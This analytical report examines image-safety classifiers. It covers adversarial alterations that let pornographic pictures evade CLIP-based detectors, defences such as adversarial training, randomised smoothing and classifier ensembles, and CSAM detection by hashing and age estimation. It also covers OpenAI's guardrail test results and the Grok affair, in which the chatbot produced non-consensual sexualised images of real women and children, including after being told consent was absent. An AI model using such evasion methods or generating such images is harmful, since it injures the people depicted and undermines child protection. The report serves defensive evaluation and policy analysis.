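The deliberate tests required access to each classifier's inner workings, which outsiders don't normally have for a commercial product. Qu and colleagues left out GPT-4V because they lacked that access, so its absence from the table doesn't mean it is robust. But many companies build their classifiers on public models such as CLIP, and access to the public model alone can be enough to evade the classifier. Croce and colleagues tested this on LAION's detector, using CLIP to calculate the changes without the layer that makes the final decision. The detector caught 99.6% of unaltered pornographic pictures but only 28.2% of altered ones. LAION had used this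 detector to remove about 176 million pictures from a public collection for training image models, so altered pictures that get past it could end up in future versions of the collection.

### Training on altered pictures

Adversarial training exposes a network to harmful changes while it learns. At each step, the training program looks for the small change that does the most damage and then adjusts the network to resist it. Croce and colleagues trained a version of CLIP this way with the loss

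L = max ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖², over all changes δ within a set limit

where φ₀(x) is the original network's embedding of the unaltered picture and φ(x + δ) is the new network's embedding of the altered one. The loss is small only if even the worst change leaves the embedding close to the original.

They then built a simple detector that compares each picture with 1,000 stored ones, half neutral and half pornographic, and gives it the label of the closest match. The table shows the share of pictures that each detector judged correctly after changes of up to about 3% to each colour value. Unlike Qu and colleagues, they count every picture, including those that a detector got wrong before any change.

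| Detector | Safe, unaltered | Unsafe, unaltered | Safe, altered | Unsafe, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 98.2% | 99.6% | 13.1% | 28.2% |
| Standard CLIP | 95.4% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Adversarially trained CLIP | 92.2% | 98.4% | 56.4% | 82.8% |

Adversarial training raised the share of altered unsafe pictures that the detector caught from 4.2% to 82.8%, even though the changes were twice as large as those used in training. It also raised the rate of wrongful flags on unaltered pictures from 4.6% to 7.8%. Someone could also alter a harmless picture so that a guardrail flags it, and the adversarially trained detector still wrongly flagged 43.6% of altered safe pictures.

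The loss of accuracy depends on the method. Croce and colleagues also tried a version trained on labelled pictures of ordinary objects. In a harder test with a third category for suggestive pictures, this version recognised 79.0% of unaltered pornographic pictures, compared with 92.2% for the version described above. Both versions lost accuracy on general image classification.

Ordinary retraining can also seem to help. The retrained LLaVA had a robust accuracy of at least 92.6% in every test on UnsafeBench pictures, although Qu and colleagues had not trained it on altered ones. This large improvement may partly be because the tests were poorly matched to the new model. *RRISE* (2026) notes that defences supported only by test results remain vulnerable to attacks adapted to them.

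### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing provides a mathematical guarantee instead. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original picture barely alters the overall collection of noisy copies, as *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains, so it can't alter the vote much either. For a yes-or-no decision, the answer can't change as long as the picture changes by less than

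R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, which are on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee covers every possible change smaller than R. In practice it holds only with high probability, because the system estimates p from a sample of copies.

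The radius R is small. If σ is 0.25 and 90% of the copies get the same answer, R is 0.32. Changing all 150,528 colour values by 1%, as the UnsafeBench tests allowed, moves the image a distance of 3.9, about twelve times R. Even if 100,000 copies all got the same answer, R would be only about 0.95 at 99.9% confidence. Stronger noise increases R for the same level of agreement, but it also hides more of the picture. A slightly different exposure can take a photograph outside the radius, and a redrawn version is far outside it.

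An operator can extend the guarantee for unsafe verdicts by flagging a picture when only a small share τ of the noisy copies look unsafe. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, give the radius as

R = σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

where p is now the share of copies that look unsafe. In the example above, lowering τ from 50% to 10% doubles the radius to 0.64. But the system would then flag any harmless picture for which more than a tenth of the copies look unsafe, so wrongful flags would rise.

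Delattre and colleagues also study filters that judge a picture and a text together, where each may be harmless alone. They prove that separate guarantees for the picture and the text can't simply be combined, because someone might change both. Their method gives a single guarantee that covers both a limited change to the picture and a limited number of changed words. They tested it on hateful memes, not sexual images.

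*Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) reports that smoothing also works for programs that return a number, so in principle it could limit how far a small change to an image moves an age estimate. But if an estimator mistakes a 17-year-old for an adult, smoothing can guarantee the same mistake on slightly altered copies. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet imply security.

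The method also takes a lot of computing time. *RRISE* cites an earlier study that used up to 100,000 noisy copies per picture and needed more than 1,500 hours of graphics-processor time for 50,000 pictures, or about 108 seconds each. At that rate, a service that checks a million pictures a day would need about 1,250 graphics processors running constantly.

### Several dissimilar classifiers

A change designed to fool one classifier may not fool another that works differently. *RAID* (2025) tested this with seven detectors of generated images, applying the changes designed for each to the other six. Each set of changes had a success rate of 7.5% or less against at least one other detector. The changes carried over mainly between detectors with similar designs, so using two versions of the same network would add little protection. *RAID* also found that a detector's accuracy on unaltered pictures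 did not predict its robustness.

Croce and colleagues combined LAION's detector with the adversarially trained one and rejected any picture that either flagged. Together, they caught 91.0% of the altered pornographic pictures, compared with 28.2% for LAION's detector alone. The true figure for these changes may be higher, because the test used separate changes designed for each detector, and it is harder for one altered picture to fool both.

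Adding the second detector raised the rate of wrongful flags on unaltered safe pictures from 1.8% to 10.4%. Suppose a service has a million pictures, including 100 violations, ten of which someone has altered. At the rates in this test, the second detector would catch about six more violations and wrongly flag about 86,000 more harmless pictures.

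## Detecting sexual images of minors that no database contains

Police forces and hotlines keep databases of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that their staff have confirmed, and online services use these databases to recognise copies. A newly made image isn't in any of them. To catch it, software has to determine from the picture alone whether it is sexual and whether the person in it is a minor, and it can get either wrong.

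### How hash matching works

A cryptographic hash, the kind of code used in provenance labels, changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it can match only exact copies. Perceptual hashing gives similar codes to pictures that look alike. A simple version works like this:

1. Shrink the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down.
2. Compare each square with the one to its right, and write 1 if the left one is brighter and 0 if it isn't. This gives a code of 64 digits.
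3. Count how many digits differ from each code in the database.
4. Declare a match if the count is small, say 8 or fewer.

Resizing a picture or brightening it slightly hardly affects which squares are brighter than their neighbours, so a copy might differ from the original in two or three digits. Unrelated pictures typically differ in about 32 digits. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which Facebook and Reddit use, computes a more complex code. According to *CaseLinker* (2026), PhotoDNA recognises known images even after resizing, cropping and colour changes.

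But hash matching only finds copies of images already in the database. A new photograph has its own pattern of light and dark, so even if the database contains other pictures of the same child, the new photograph's hash may be no closer to theirs than a landscape's would be. Accepting looser matches wouldn't help much, because most of the extra matches would be unrelated pictures.

British border officers can scan a phone in about 15 seconds for images in the police's Child Abuse Image Database, which holds millions of files. The Home Office acknowledges in its factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that the scan finds nothing if a phone holds only images that are not in the database.

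The factsheet also cites the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it taken down. The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385% in a year. That percentage implies only 13 videos in 2024, so it is large mostly because the starting figure was tiny. Still, hash matching can't detect a new video until an analyst confirms it and adds its hash. A company that runs an image generator can use hash matching on the pictures its users upload, but the method is of little use on the output, because the generator makes a new picture each time.

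In November 2026 Ofcom extended its hash-matching rules to more sites, including pornography services, according to the IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that large platforms will also have to look for CSAM that nobody has seen before, but only in content that users share publicly. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

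### Two scores and a rule, or one model

A developer can combine an age estimator with a sexual-content classifier. The system flags a picture if

s > tₛ and a < tₐ

where s is the sexual-content score, a is the estimated age of the youngest person in the picture, and tₛ and tₐ are the two thresholds. The developer can train both programs on lawful pictures, such as portraits of people whose ages are known and adult pornography. When the system makes a mistake, a reviewer can see which score caused it. Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024), in *Detecting sexually explicit content*, chose this design for a system they are building with Dyżurnet, a Polish hotline, because they consider separate modules more flexible.

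The alternative is to train one model on confirmed CSAM, adult pornography and harmless pictures to tell the three apart directly. Gutfeter and colleagues list a classifier from Thorn, an American nonprofit, as an example. A single model can learn from combinations of cues that neither separate score captures. However, only the police, hotlines and other authorised bodies can hold the training pictures, and it is harder to find out why the model flagged a picture. The model may also learn accidental features of one police collection, such as the look of a particular camera, and then do worse on pictures from elsewhere.

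Some systems mix the two designs. In *Leveraging deep neural networks to fight child pornography* (2018), Vitorino, Avila and colleagues trained networks on lawful pictures and then fine-tuned them on CSAM. According to Gutfeter and colleagues, the resulting system still decides in two steps, first separating pornographic pictures from others and then separating CSAM from adult pornography.

A rule with two thresholds also discards information. Suppose both programs return well-calibrated probabilities, and the rule flags a picture if each is above 50%. A picture with a 99% chance of being sexual and a 45% chance of showing a minor is not flagged, while one with 55% for both is. If the two judgments are independent, the unflagged picture has about a 45% chance of being CSAM and the flagged one about 30%. Multiplying the probabilities and applying one threshold to the product would rank the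 two pictures correctly.

### Published results

Few teams have published tests on real CSAM. Macedo, Costa and dos Santos (2018), in *A Benchmark Methodology for Child Pornography Detection*, built a collection of more than 2,000 lawful and illegal pictures with the Brazilian Federal Police. Their system, which combined an age estimator with a pornography detector, classified 79.84% of the pictures correctly and did better than two tools the police were using at the time.

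*STRIKE* (2026), a survey of cybercrime, puts the accuracy of machine-learning CSAM detectors between 70% and 85%. The range comes from a single earlier source, so it shouldn't count as evidence about the newest systems.

The Polish team tested its sexual-content classifier on 7,688 images from the hotline, whose staff had labelled 4,918 of them sexually explicit and 2,770 neutral. The best versions were about 90.2% accurate. Labelling every image explicit would have given 64% accuracy.

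Members of the public had reported most of these images to the hotline, so even the neutral ones were difficult to classify, and 1,206 of them contained nudity or mild erotica. The classifier did much better on everyday photographs, wrongly flagging 0.8% of them, or 8,000 in every million. An early version tended to flag people eating and close-ups of hands, and the team fixed this by training it on more neutral pictures.

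The 90.2% measures only whether an image is sexual, so it isn't comparable with the Brazilian result, which includes the judgment about age. It is also weak evidence of performance on images of boys, because about 45% of the people staff had marked in the hotline's images were girls and only 3% were boys.

Age estimation errors are concentrated just below 18. An estimator that researchers tuned for criminal investigations correctly classified only 68% of 16- and 17-year-olds, though this was four times the share for the general-purpose estimator they started from. Age estimators have improved since then, but NIST's tests show the same pattern.

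### What happens when two scores must agree

Suppose an age estimator and a sexual-content classifier each catch 90% of the CSAM they check. If their errors are independent, a system that requires both to flag an image catches 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. For the system to catch 90%, each would need a recall of about 95%.

The errors are probably not independent. For two classifiers with the same recall r, the general formula is

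joint recall = r² + ρ · r(1 − r)

where ρ is the correlation between their successes. It is 1 if they always catch and miss the same images. With a recall of 90% each, joint recall is 81% if ρ is 0 and 90% if ρ is 1.

When both classifiers tend to miss the same images, joint recall goes up, because fewer images are lost to an error by just one of them. But the misses are concentrated in one kind of image. For example, a dark or badly cropped picture may hide both the face and what the sexual-content classifier needs. Suppose a fifth of the illegal images are like this, and each classifier catches 60% of them and 97.5% of the rest. Each classifier then has a recall of 90%, and both catch about 83% of all the illegal images but only 36% of those with a hidden face.

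Adult styling can have the opposite effect. It may raise the sexual-content score while making a teenager look older, so one classifier flags the image and the other misses it. A sexual-content classifier trained on adult pornography may also do worst on images of people who most obviously look like children. In both cases the two classifiers miss different images. If each has a recall of 90%, their joint recall then falls below 81%, but no lower than 80%.

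Wrongful flags are harder to estimate because multiplying the two programs' error rates gives too low a figure. If each program wrongly flags 1% of harmless pictures, multiplying gives 1 wrongful flag in 10,000. But many harmless pictures are sexual or show a child, so one program is right to respond, and an error by the other is enough to cause a wrongful flag.

The table shows this for a hypothetical service with a million pictures. The sexual-content classifier flags 90% of sexual pictures and 2% of others. The age classifier flags 90% of minors and 10% of adults. The two classifiers' errors are independent within each row.

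| Kind of picture | Number | Flagged by both | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, not sexual | 800,000 | 0.2% | 1,600 |
| Minor, not sexual | 150,000 | 1.8% | 2,700 |
| Adult, sexual | 49,900 | 9% | 4,491 |
| Minor, sexual | 100 | 81% | 81 |

Fewer than 1% of the 8,872 flags are correct. Lawful sexual pictures of adults make up 5% of the service's pictures and about half of its flags. On a pornography site, nearly every picture would be of that kind, so the sexual-content score would rule out very few pictures and the system would be little better than an age estimator alone. When parents share photographs of their children at the beach, the age estimator is right to detect minors, so avoiding a false flag depends almost entirely on the sexual-content classifier.

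Pictures of several people make this worse, because the rule uses the youngest estimate. If the age classifier wrongly flags 10% of adults and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one person in 34% of pictures that show four adults.

### Testing on substitutes

Possessing CSAM is a crime, so most researchers can't collect it to train or test a classifier. The Polish team worked around this by sending its programs to the hotline's isolated server and getting back only aggregated results. The team couldn't look at the images to find out why the classifier had made a mistake or to check labels they suspected were wrong.

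Researchers without such a partner use lawful substitutes, such as adult pornography or ordinary pictures of children. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) warn in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that results on substitutes may not carry over to the real material, which could lead researchers to overstate their results or miss important failures. To measure how large the difference can be, Gutfeter and colleagues compared a classifier trained on the hotline's images with one trained only on adult pornography and everyday photographs.

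| Training pictures | Accuracy on hotline images | Accuracy on an adult pornography test |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline images | 89.6% | 74.5% |
| Lawful substitutes | 71.0% | 79.4% |

A team that had only the adult pornography test would have picked the classifier trained on substitutes. On the hotline's images, that classifier was only seven percentage points better than a program that labeled every image explicit.

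Children's appearance may not fully explain the gap. Many frames in the adult collection weren't explicit under the hotline's definition, and many were nearly identical because they came from videos. A better set of substitutes might narrow the gap, but confirming that would require testing on real CSAM.

Secrecy also makes independent checks rare. Mai and colleagues point out that publishing a detector, or the signal it relies on, can help offenders avoid it. In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the company and waits for a fix before publishing. That doesn't work with companies that sell software for undressing people in photographs, because they profit from what the researcher wants to stop.

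Regulators face the same shortage of evidence. Before Ofcom can order a British service to use a particular tool to look for CSAM, the tool must be accredited against accuracy standards set by the government. Martin reports that these standards came into force in September 2026 and that by mid-November Ofcom had announced no accredited tool. Ofcom still said that it had "a high degree of confidence" in tools that detect CSAM images. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom had advised the government in May to base accreditation on audits and had rejected mandatory independent testing. Audits are easier to arrange than independent tests because so few organisations can hold the test images, but an audit that relies on the developer's own results is limited by the quality of the developer's test set.

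### Who may test an image generator

Testing whether a generator will produce CSAM also carries legal risk. Developers usually look for weaknesses by trying to make their own product break its rules, but if the guardrails fail during a CSAM test, the developer has created an illegal image. The British government told the House of Lords on 27 November 2025 that AI developers and public safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" if they tested for this (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

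The government had proposed a remedy two weeks earlier. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), the Home Office minister Lord Hanson announced amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill on testing AI models for CSAM, non-consensual intimate images and extreme pornography. The amendments would give people authorised by the government a defence against prosecution.

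Parliament passed the bill, and section 111, which deals with testing, came into force on 29 June 2026. But nobody can use the defence yet, because the section only allows the government to create it through regulations. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires both Houses of Parliament to approve the draft regulations first. Mai and colleagues, several of whom work at the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote in November that the defence was not yet operational.

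Once authorisations are available, the government will be able to attach conditions to them and withdraw them. The defence in section 111 covers only testing whether technology can create prohibited material or help someone create it, so it suits a company checking whether its generator's guardrails work. A hosting service measuring how well its classifier recognises CSAM doesn't obviously qualify, because a classifier doesn't create anything.

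Mai and colleagues found no comparable exemption in US federal or state law that would let an approved organisation test whether an AI system can produce CSAM. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that entirely invented images are protected speech unless they are obscene or show an actual, identifiable child. Obscenity depends partly on community standards and on whether the work has serious artistic or other value. A developer can't know in advance whether a test image will be protected, so the ruling gives it little practical room to experiment.

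Developers can still test some parts of a system without making an illegal image. For example, they can disconnect the generator and check whether the software refuses forbidden requests. This tests the check on the prompt but not the check on the finished picture.

Researchers have also looked for ways to examine a model without having it produce pictures. In one such method, Gaussian probing, which Mai and colleagues describe, software feeds random noise through an image generator and its add-on file, a small file that adapts the generator to a particular kind of picture. The software records the network's internal activity, which a classifier uses to estimate whether someone has specialised the add-on for CSAM. This identifies generators that someone has adapted for abuse, but a company with a general-purpose generator needs to know how often its guardrails fail.

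*Position*, a July 2026 paper on preventing AI-generated CSAM, reports that sites hosting AI models mostly remove models after someone flags them instead of evaluating them before giving people access. Some sites block uploads whose hashes match those of models known to be optimised for CSAM. This doesn't catch newly trained models, just as checking images against a police database doesn't catch newly made ones.

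## What deployed image guardrails caught and missed in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has published test results for the guardrails around its image and video generators since December 2024. The company ran these tests itself, but the results include error rates for complete systems, which outsiders can rarely measure.

### Sorting adults from children in uploaded photographs

The Sora system card of December 2024 described a classifier that looked for realistic children in uploaded pictures. Its precision was about 81%, so if it caught almost all the children in its test set, it also wrongly flagged about a tenth of the other pictures.

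For GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI built on this to make a classifier that labels a picture as showing no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult, or a photorealistic child. A picture that shows both an adult and a child should be labeled "child". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports results on close to 4,000 pictures, about half of which showed photorealistic people.

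| Type of picture | Number | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic person of any age | 2,033 | 90.5% | 99% |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 80% | 77.6% |
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 80% | 97% |

The classifier missed 3% of the children, or about 33 pictures. It did much worse on adults, getting about 206 of the 919 wrong. It failed to recognise only about 20 photorealistic people of any age as photorealistic, so most of those 206 adults, or about a fifth of all the adults in the test, must have been labelled as children.

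OpenAI chose this balance by tuning the classifier to label borderline cases as children. At launch, the company didn't allow edits to photographs of children, so adults whom the classifier mistook for children couldn't edit pictures of themselves. The card doesn't give the ages of the adults in the test. If OpenAI picked young-looking adults to make the test hard, the problem would affect a smaller share of ordinary users than of those tested. The card also doesn't break down the missed children by age, though NIST's results suggest that most would be older teenagers.

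OpenAI also ran a classifier from Thorn on uploads and generated images to find new CSAM, and its own classifier to block generated sexual content involving minors. The child-safety part of the card gives no error rates for either.

### Tests of the whole GPT-4o system

OpenAI tested the complete system on three sets of requests. For the first, it built an automated test from thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get around the guardrails. The second contained thousands of software-generated conversations, some with uploaded pictures. The third contained text requests meant to resemble real use.

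The table gives the share of unsafe results and the share of acceptable requests that the system refused. "Blocking" means the checks on prompts and finished images. "Both" adds refusals by the chat model. The last two rows cover only erotic content.

| Test set | Unsafe, blocking | Unsafe, both | Wrongly refused, blocking | Wrongly refused, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
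| Written by software | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Realistic text requests | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Erotic, human-curated | 2.9% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
| Erotic, written by software | 1.0% | 0.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% |

On the outside testers' requests, the chat model's refusals cut unsafe results by 1.6 percentage points but raised wrongful refusals by 8.5 points. They made little difference to either on the realistic requests.

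Oddly, the unsafe rate was highest on the realistic requests. OpenAI doesn't explain this. Perhaps requests written to break the rules tend to do so blatantly, which makes them easier to catch. The realistic set drew on several safety categories, so 7.1% isn't the share of unsafe images in ordinary traffic. The set contained only text, so it couldn't measure how well the guardrails handled edits to uploaded photographs.

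### The two cards from 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI changed what it measured for its *System Card* (2026) on ChatGPT Images 2.0. It generated images from prompts written to cause violations and checked which of the violating images its guardrails would have stopped. It tested the standard, instant mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons and uses tools before it generates an image.

| | Instant | Thinking |
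|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Recall of the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Recall of the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Recall of the two combined | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violations missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Safe outcomes, out of all images | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The guardrails missed one violation in eight in thinking mode and one in 25 in instant mode. The two modes look equally safe in the last row because thinking mode produced fewer bad images, as OpenAI had trained it to turn a forbidden request into an acceptable picture. The violations that remained may have been subtler and so harder to catch.

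Combining the two checks worked about as well as it would have if their errors were independent. In instant mode, both checks missed 3.9% of the violations, compared with an expected 2.9% (12.7% × 22.8%). In thinking mode, both missed 12.5%, compared with an expected 12.0%.

All of these figures depend on the grader, an AI model that judged each image ten times and used the consensus. If the grader and the safety model wrongly accept the same images, those images count as safe and the published recall is too high.

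The September card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 separates the results by policy. The table shows what happened to requests for sexual images on the two Images 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare, and on Images 2.0.

| Model | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |

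The apparent fourfold improvement from Images 2.0 to Sunburst probably rests on very few unsafe images. The percentages fit a set of 193 prompts, with four unsafe images from Images 2.0, two from Flare and one from Sunburst. With one failure in 193, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 2.9%. OpenAI notes that none of the differences shown in unsafe images is statistically significant.

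Results from different cards aren't comparable. Images 2.0 let through 0.9% across all policies in the April test and 1.64% in the September test. The September test counts every blocked request as a success, without checking whether the request would have produced a bad image.

Unlike the 2025 card, neither 2026 card reports how often the system refuses acceptable requests, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI reduced unsafe images by refusing more. The 2026 cards also give no separate figures for sexual images of minors or of real people. The September card puts compromising depictions of real people in an "other" category, along with religious figures and attempts to bypass the guardrails. Sunburst showed an unsafe image for 1.64% of requests in that category.

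### The Grok affair

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. In late 2025 any X user could reply to someone else's photograph and ask Grok's public account to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, traces a surge in images posted by Grok to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine. Many of the later images were photographs of real women altered to show them in revealing clothing or sexual poses, and some showed children.

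xAI called the problem "isolated" and said it was urgently fixing "lapses in safeguards", according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026).

On 9 January Grok announced that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images, though Conger and colleagues date the change to the day before. The number of images fell sharply, but the restriction did not change what subscribers could make. In *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026), the deepfakes expert Henry Ajder points out that it put no meaningful limits on the model itself. The commentator Ashley St. Clair, whose photographs users had altered, said many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. xAI responded to a request for comment with the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies."

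On 14 January, X said it had taken technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis", in a statement quoted by the German broadcaster DW. This applied to paying users too, and X also blocked some image generation by location. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still generated images of women in other swimwear and close-fitting clothes. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's separate app and website.

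A reporter from The Verge tested Grok on photographs of himself and found that it still readily undressed men. According to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*, it did so in the app, in the chatbot on X and on the website, which didn't require an account.

Reuters published *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* on 3 February 2026. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves or colleagues to Grok, according to Gairola's *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs* (2026). Grok's public account was no longer producing sexualised images in the same volume, but the chatbot sometimes still made them in private, even when the reporters said that the person hadn't consented. It didn't produce full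 nudity. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused similar requests, according to dev.ua's *Despite Mask's promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people*.

In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on the Grok platform. This shows a failure to remove images, but not whether Grok would still generate new ones.

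### Regulators' investigations

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and elsewhere opened investigations in January. Ofcom opened its case against X on 12 January but determined on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act covers images that people share on X, but not a standalone chatbot that makes an illegal image for one user. Ofcom therefore had no power over the standalone service, one of the places where Grok's restrictions were weakest.

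Ofcom planned to run its own tests of X, and of Grok on X, in February and March. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as open, with no provisional findings about illegal content. Ofcom had found that some unverified accounts could see age-restricted pornography on X, a fault not directly related to the Grok reports. After X fixed this, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, which includes CSAM and non-consensual intimate images. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

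In January, the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok. The Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, was still pending on 3 December, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban or just better enforcement of existing rules.

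### A permissive rule, a missing check or a classifier error?

These images may have gotten through because the rules allowed them, because no check enforced the rules, or because a classifier misjudged the pictures. Outsiders can't see xAI's internal logs, but the public evidence makes some of these explanations more likely than others.

A permissive rule explains much of why pictures of adults in swimwear or underwear got through. X did not announce a specific block on such edits until 14 January, two weeks into the surge, and then only for Grok's public account. If the rule covered only nudity, a nudity detector that ignored a picture of a woman in a bikini would be working correctly. Conger and colleagues report that the app and website continued to let users generate sexual content in private.

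In January, X stated a broader policy of zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation, "non-consensual nudity, and unwanted sexual content". Grok's behaviour in the Reuters tests doesn't fit that policy. The reporters told Grok that the person hadn't consented, so it didn't need to infer consent from a picture or estimate anyone's age. Either nothing checked for this information or the system ignored it.

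The differences between Grok's products also suggest that some checks were missing. A single classifier protecting all of them should have made similar mistakes everywhere, but the public account improved while the private chatbot still complied. The gap between men and women is harder to interpret because it could come from a check designed only for women or from a classifier that responds more strongly to women's bodies, which is a known bias.

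Vergnolle cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and a lawsuit alleging that xAI had failed to implement industry-standard guardrails. Neither proves that a particular check was missing. She also found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. In one of them, X rated the spread of CSAM on its platform as a "low risk item".

Ordinary classifier errors are unlikely to explain the scale. If three million requests had met guardrails that missed 0.52% of them, the rate for sexual requests in OpenAI's test of Sunburst, about 16,000 images would have got through. Even at the 12.5% miss rate of Images 2.0's thinking mode, the figure would be 375,000. The comparison is rough because OpenAI tested different requests, but the gap is very large.

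The rule on pictures of minors was clearly not permissive, so the cause was a missing check or a classifier error. A missing check seems more likely, at least for the youngest children. An age estimator could plausibly mistake a 17-year-old for an adult, but *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, found that some of the generated images showed children who appeared to be under five. At that age, a good estimator is off by less than a year on average. Some open-source estimators do overestimate children's ages by about 20 years, so a classifier error isn't impossible, but xAI would have had to choose a very poor classifier or never test it on children.

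Musk put the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. His statement doesn't explain why the system produced the image.

### Four estimates of the number of sexualised images

Researchers used software to make four counts of the images Grok had posted. Bouchaud asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite whether each image showed a person, how old the person looked, what sex they appeared to be, how much they were wearing, and whether they were a recognisable public figure. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women and another to judge whether the image was sexual, then checked a selection by eye. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that studies online abuse, combined AI-assisted classification with manual review. Nolan reports a fourth count, by the deepfake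 researcher Genevieve Oh.

| Count | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | Underwear, bikinis or similar | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | 41% |
| CCDH | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Sexual poses, revealing clothing including swimwear, or other sexual details | 65% |
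| Oh | All posts in 24 hours | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85% |

The differences are unsurprising because the groups used different dates and definitions. None of these shares measures how many images were illegal or made without consent. The CCDH's definition of sexualised could include a swimwear advertisement or a picture that someone requested of themselves. Bouchaud offers indirect evidence that only a minority of requests were for pictures of the requester. In 97.5% of replies that mentioned Grok, the user was replying to someone else's post, although not all of these replies asked for an image.

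The CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its random sample and scaled this up to Grok's total of about 4.6 million images to get the widely reported figure of three million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. *Industrial-Scale Abuse* (2026), a news article, gives the classifier's F1 score as 95%, which limits the size of the error but doesn't show whether the classifier counted too many images or too few. If that score applies to this sample, the true share of sexualised images was between 59%, if the classifier caught all of them with a precision of 90.5%, and 72%, if it had perfect precision and a recall of 90.5%. That puts the total between 2.7 and 3.3 million, before allowing for sampling error.

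The estimate for children is less certain. The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, about 0.5%, and scaled this up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, which treats an estimate as a minimum. The CCDH's definition of a sexualised image is also broader than many legal definitions of CSAM, though its count excludes images Grok made in private.

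Some of the images stayed online for days. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the images of children in the sample were still accessible on 15 January.

### Correcting a count for classifier errors

Bouchaud's best-known figure is that Gemini flagged 2% of the images as showing people who appeared to be 18 or younger. This includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, and pictures that weren't sexualised. The share Gemini flagged can also differ a lot from the true share.

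The flagged pictures are the minors the classifier catches plus the adults it wrongly flags. (For simplicity, "minor" here means anyone who appears to be 18 or younger.)

observed share = recall × true share + wrongful-flag rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share − wrongful-flag rate) / (recall − wrongful-flag rate)

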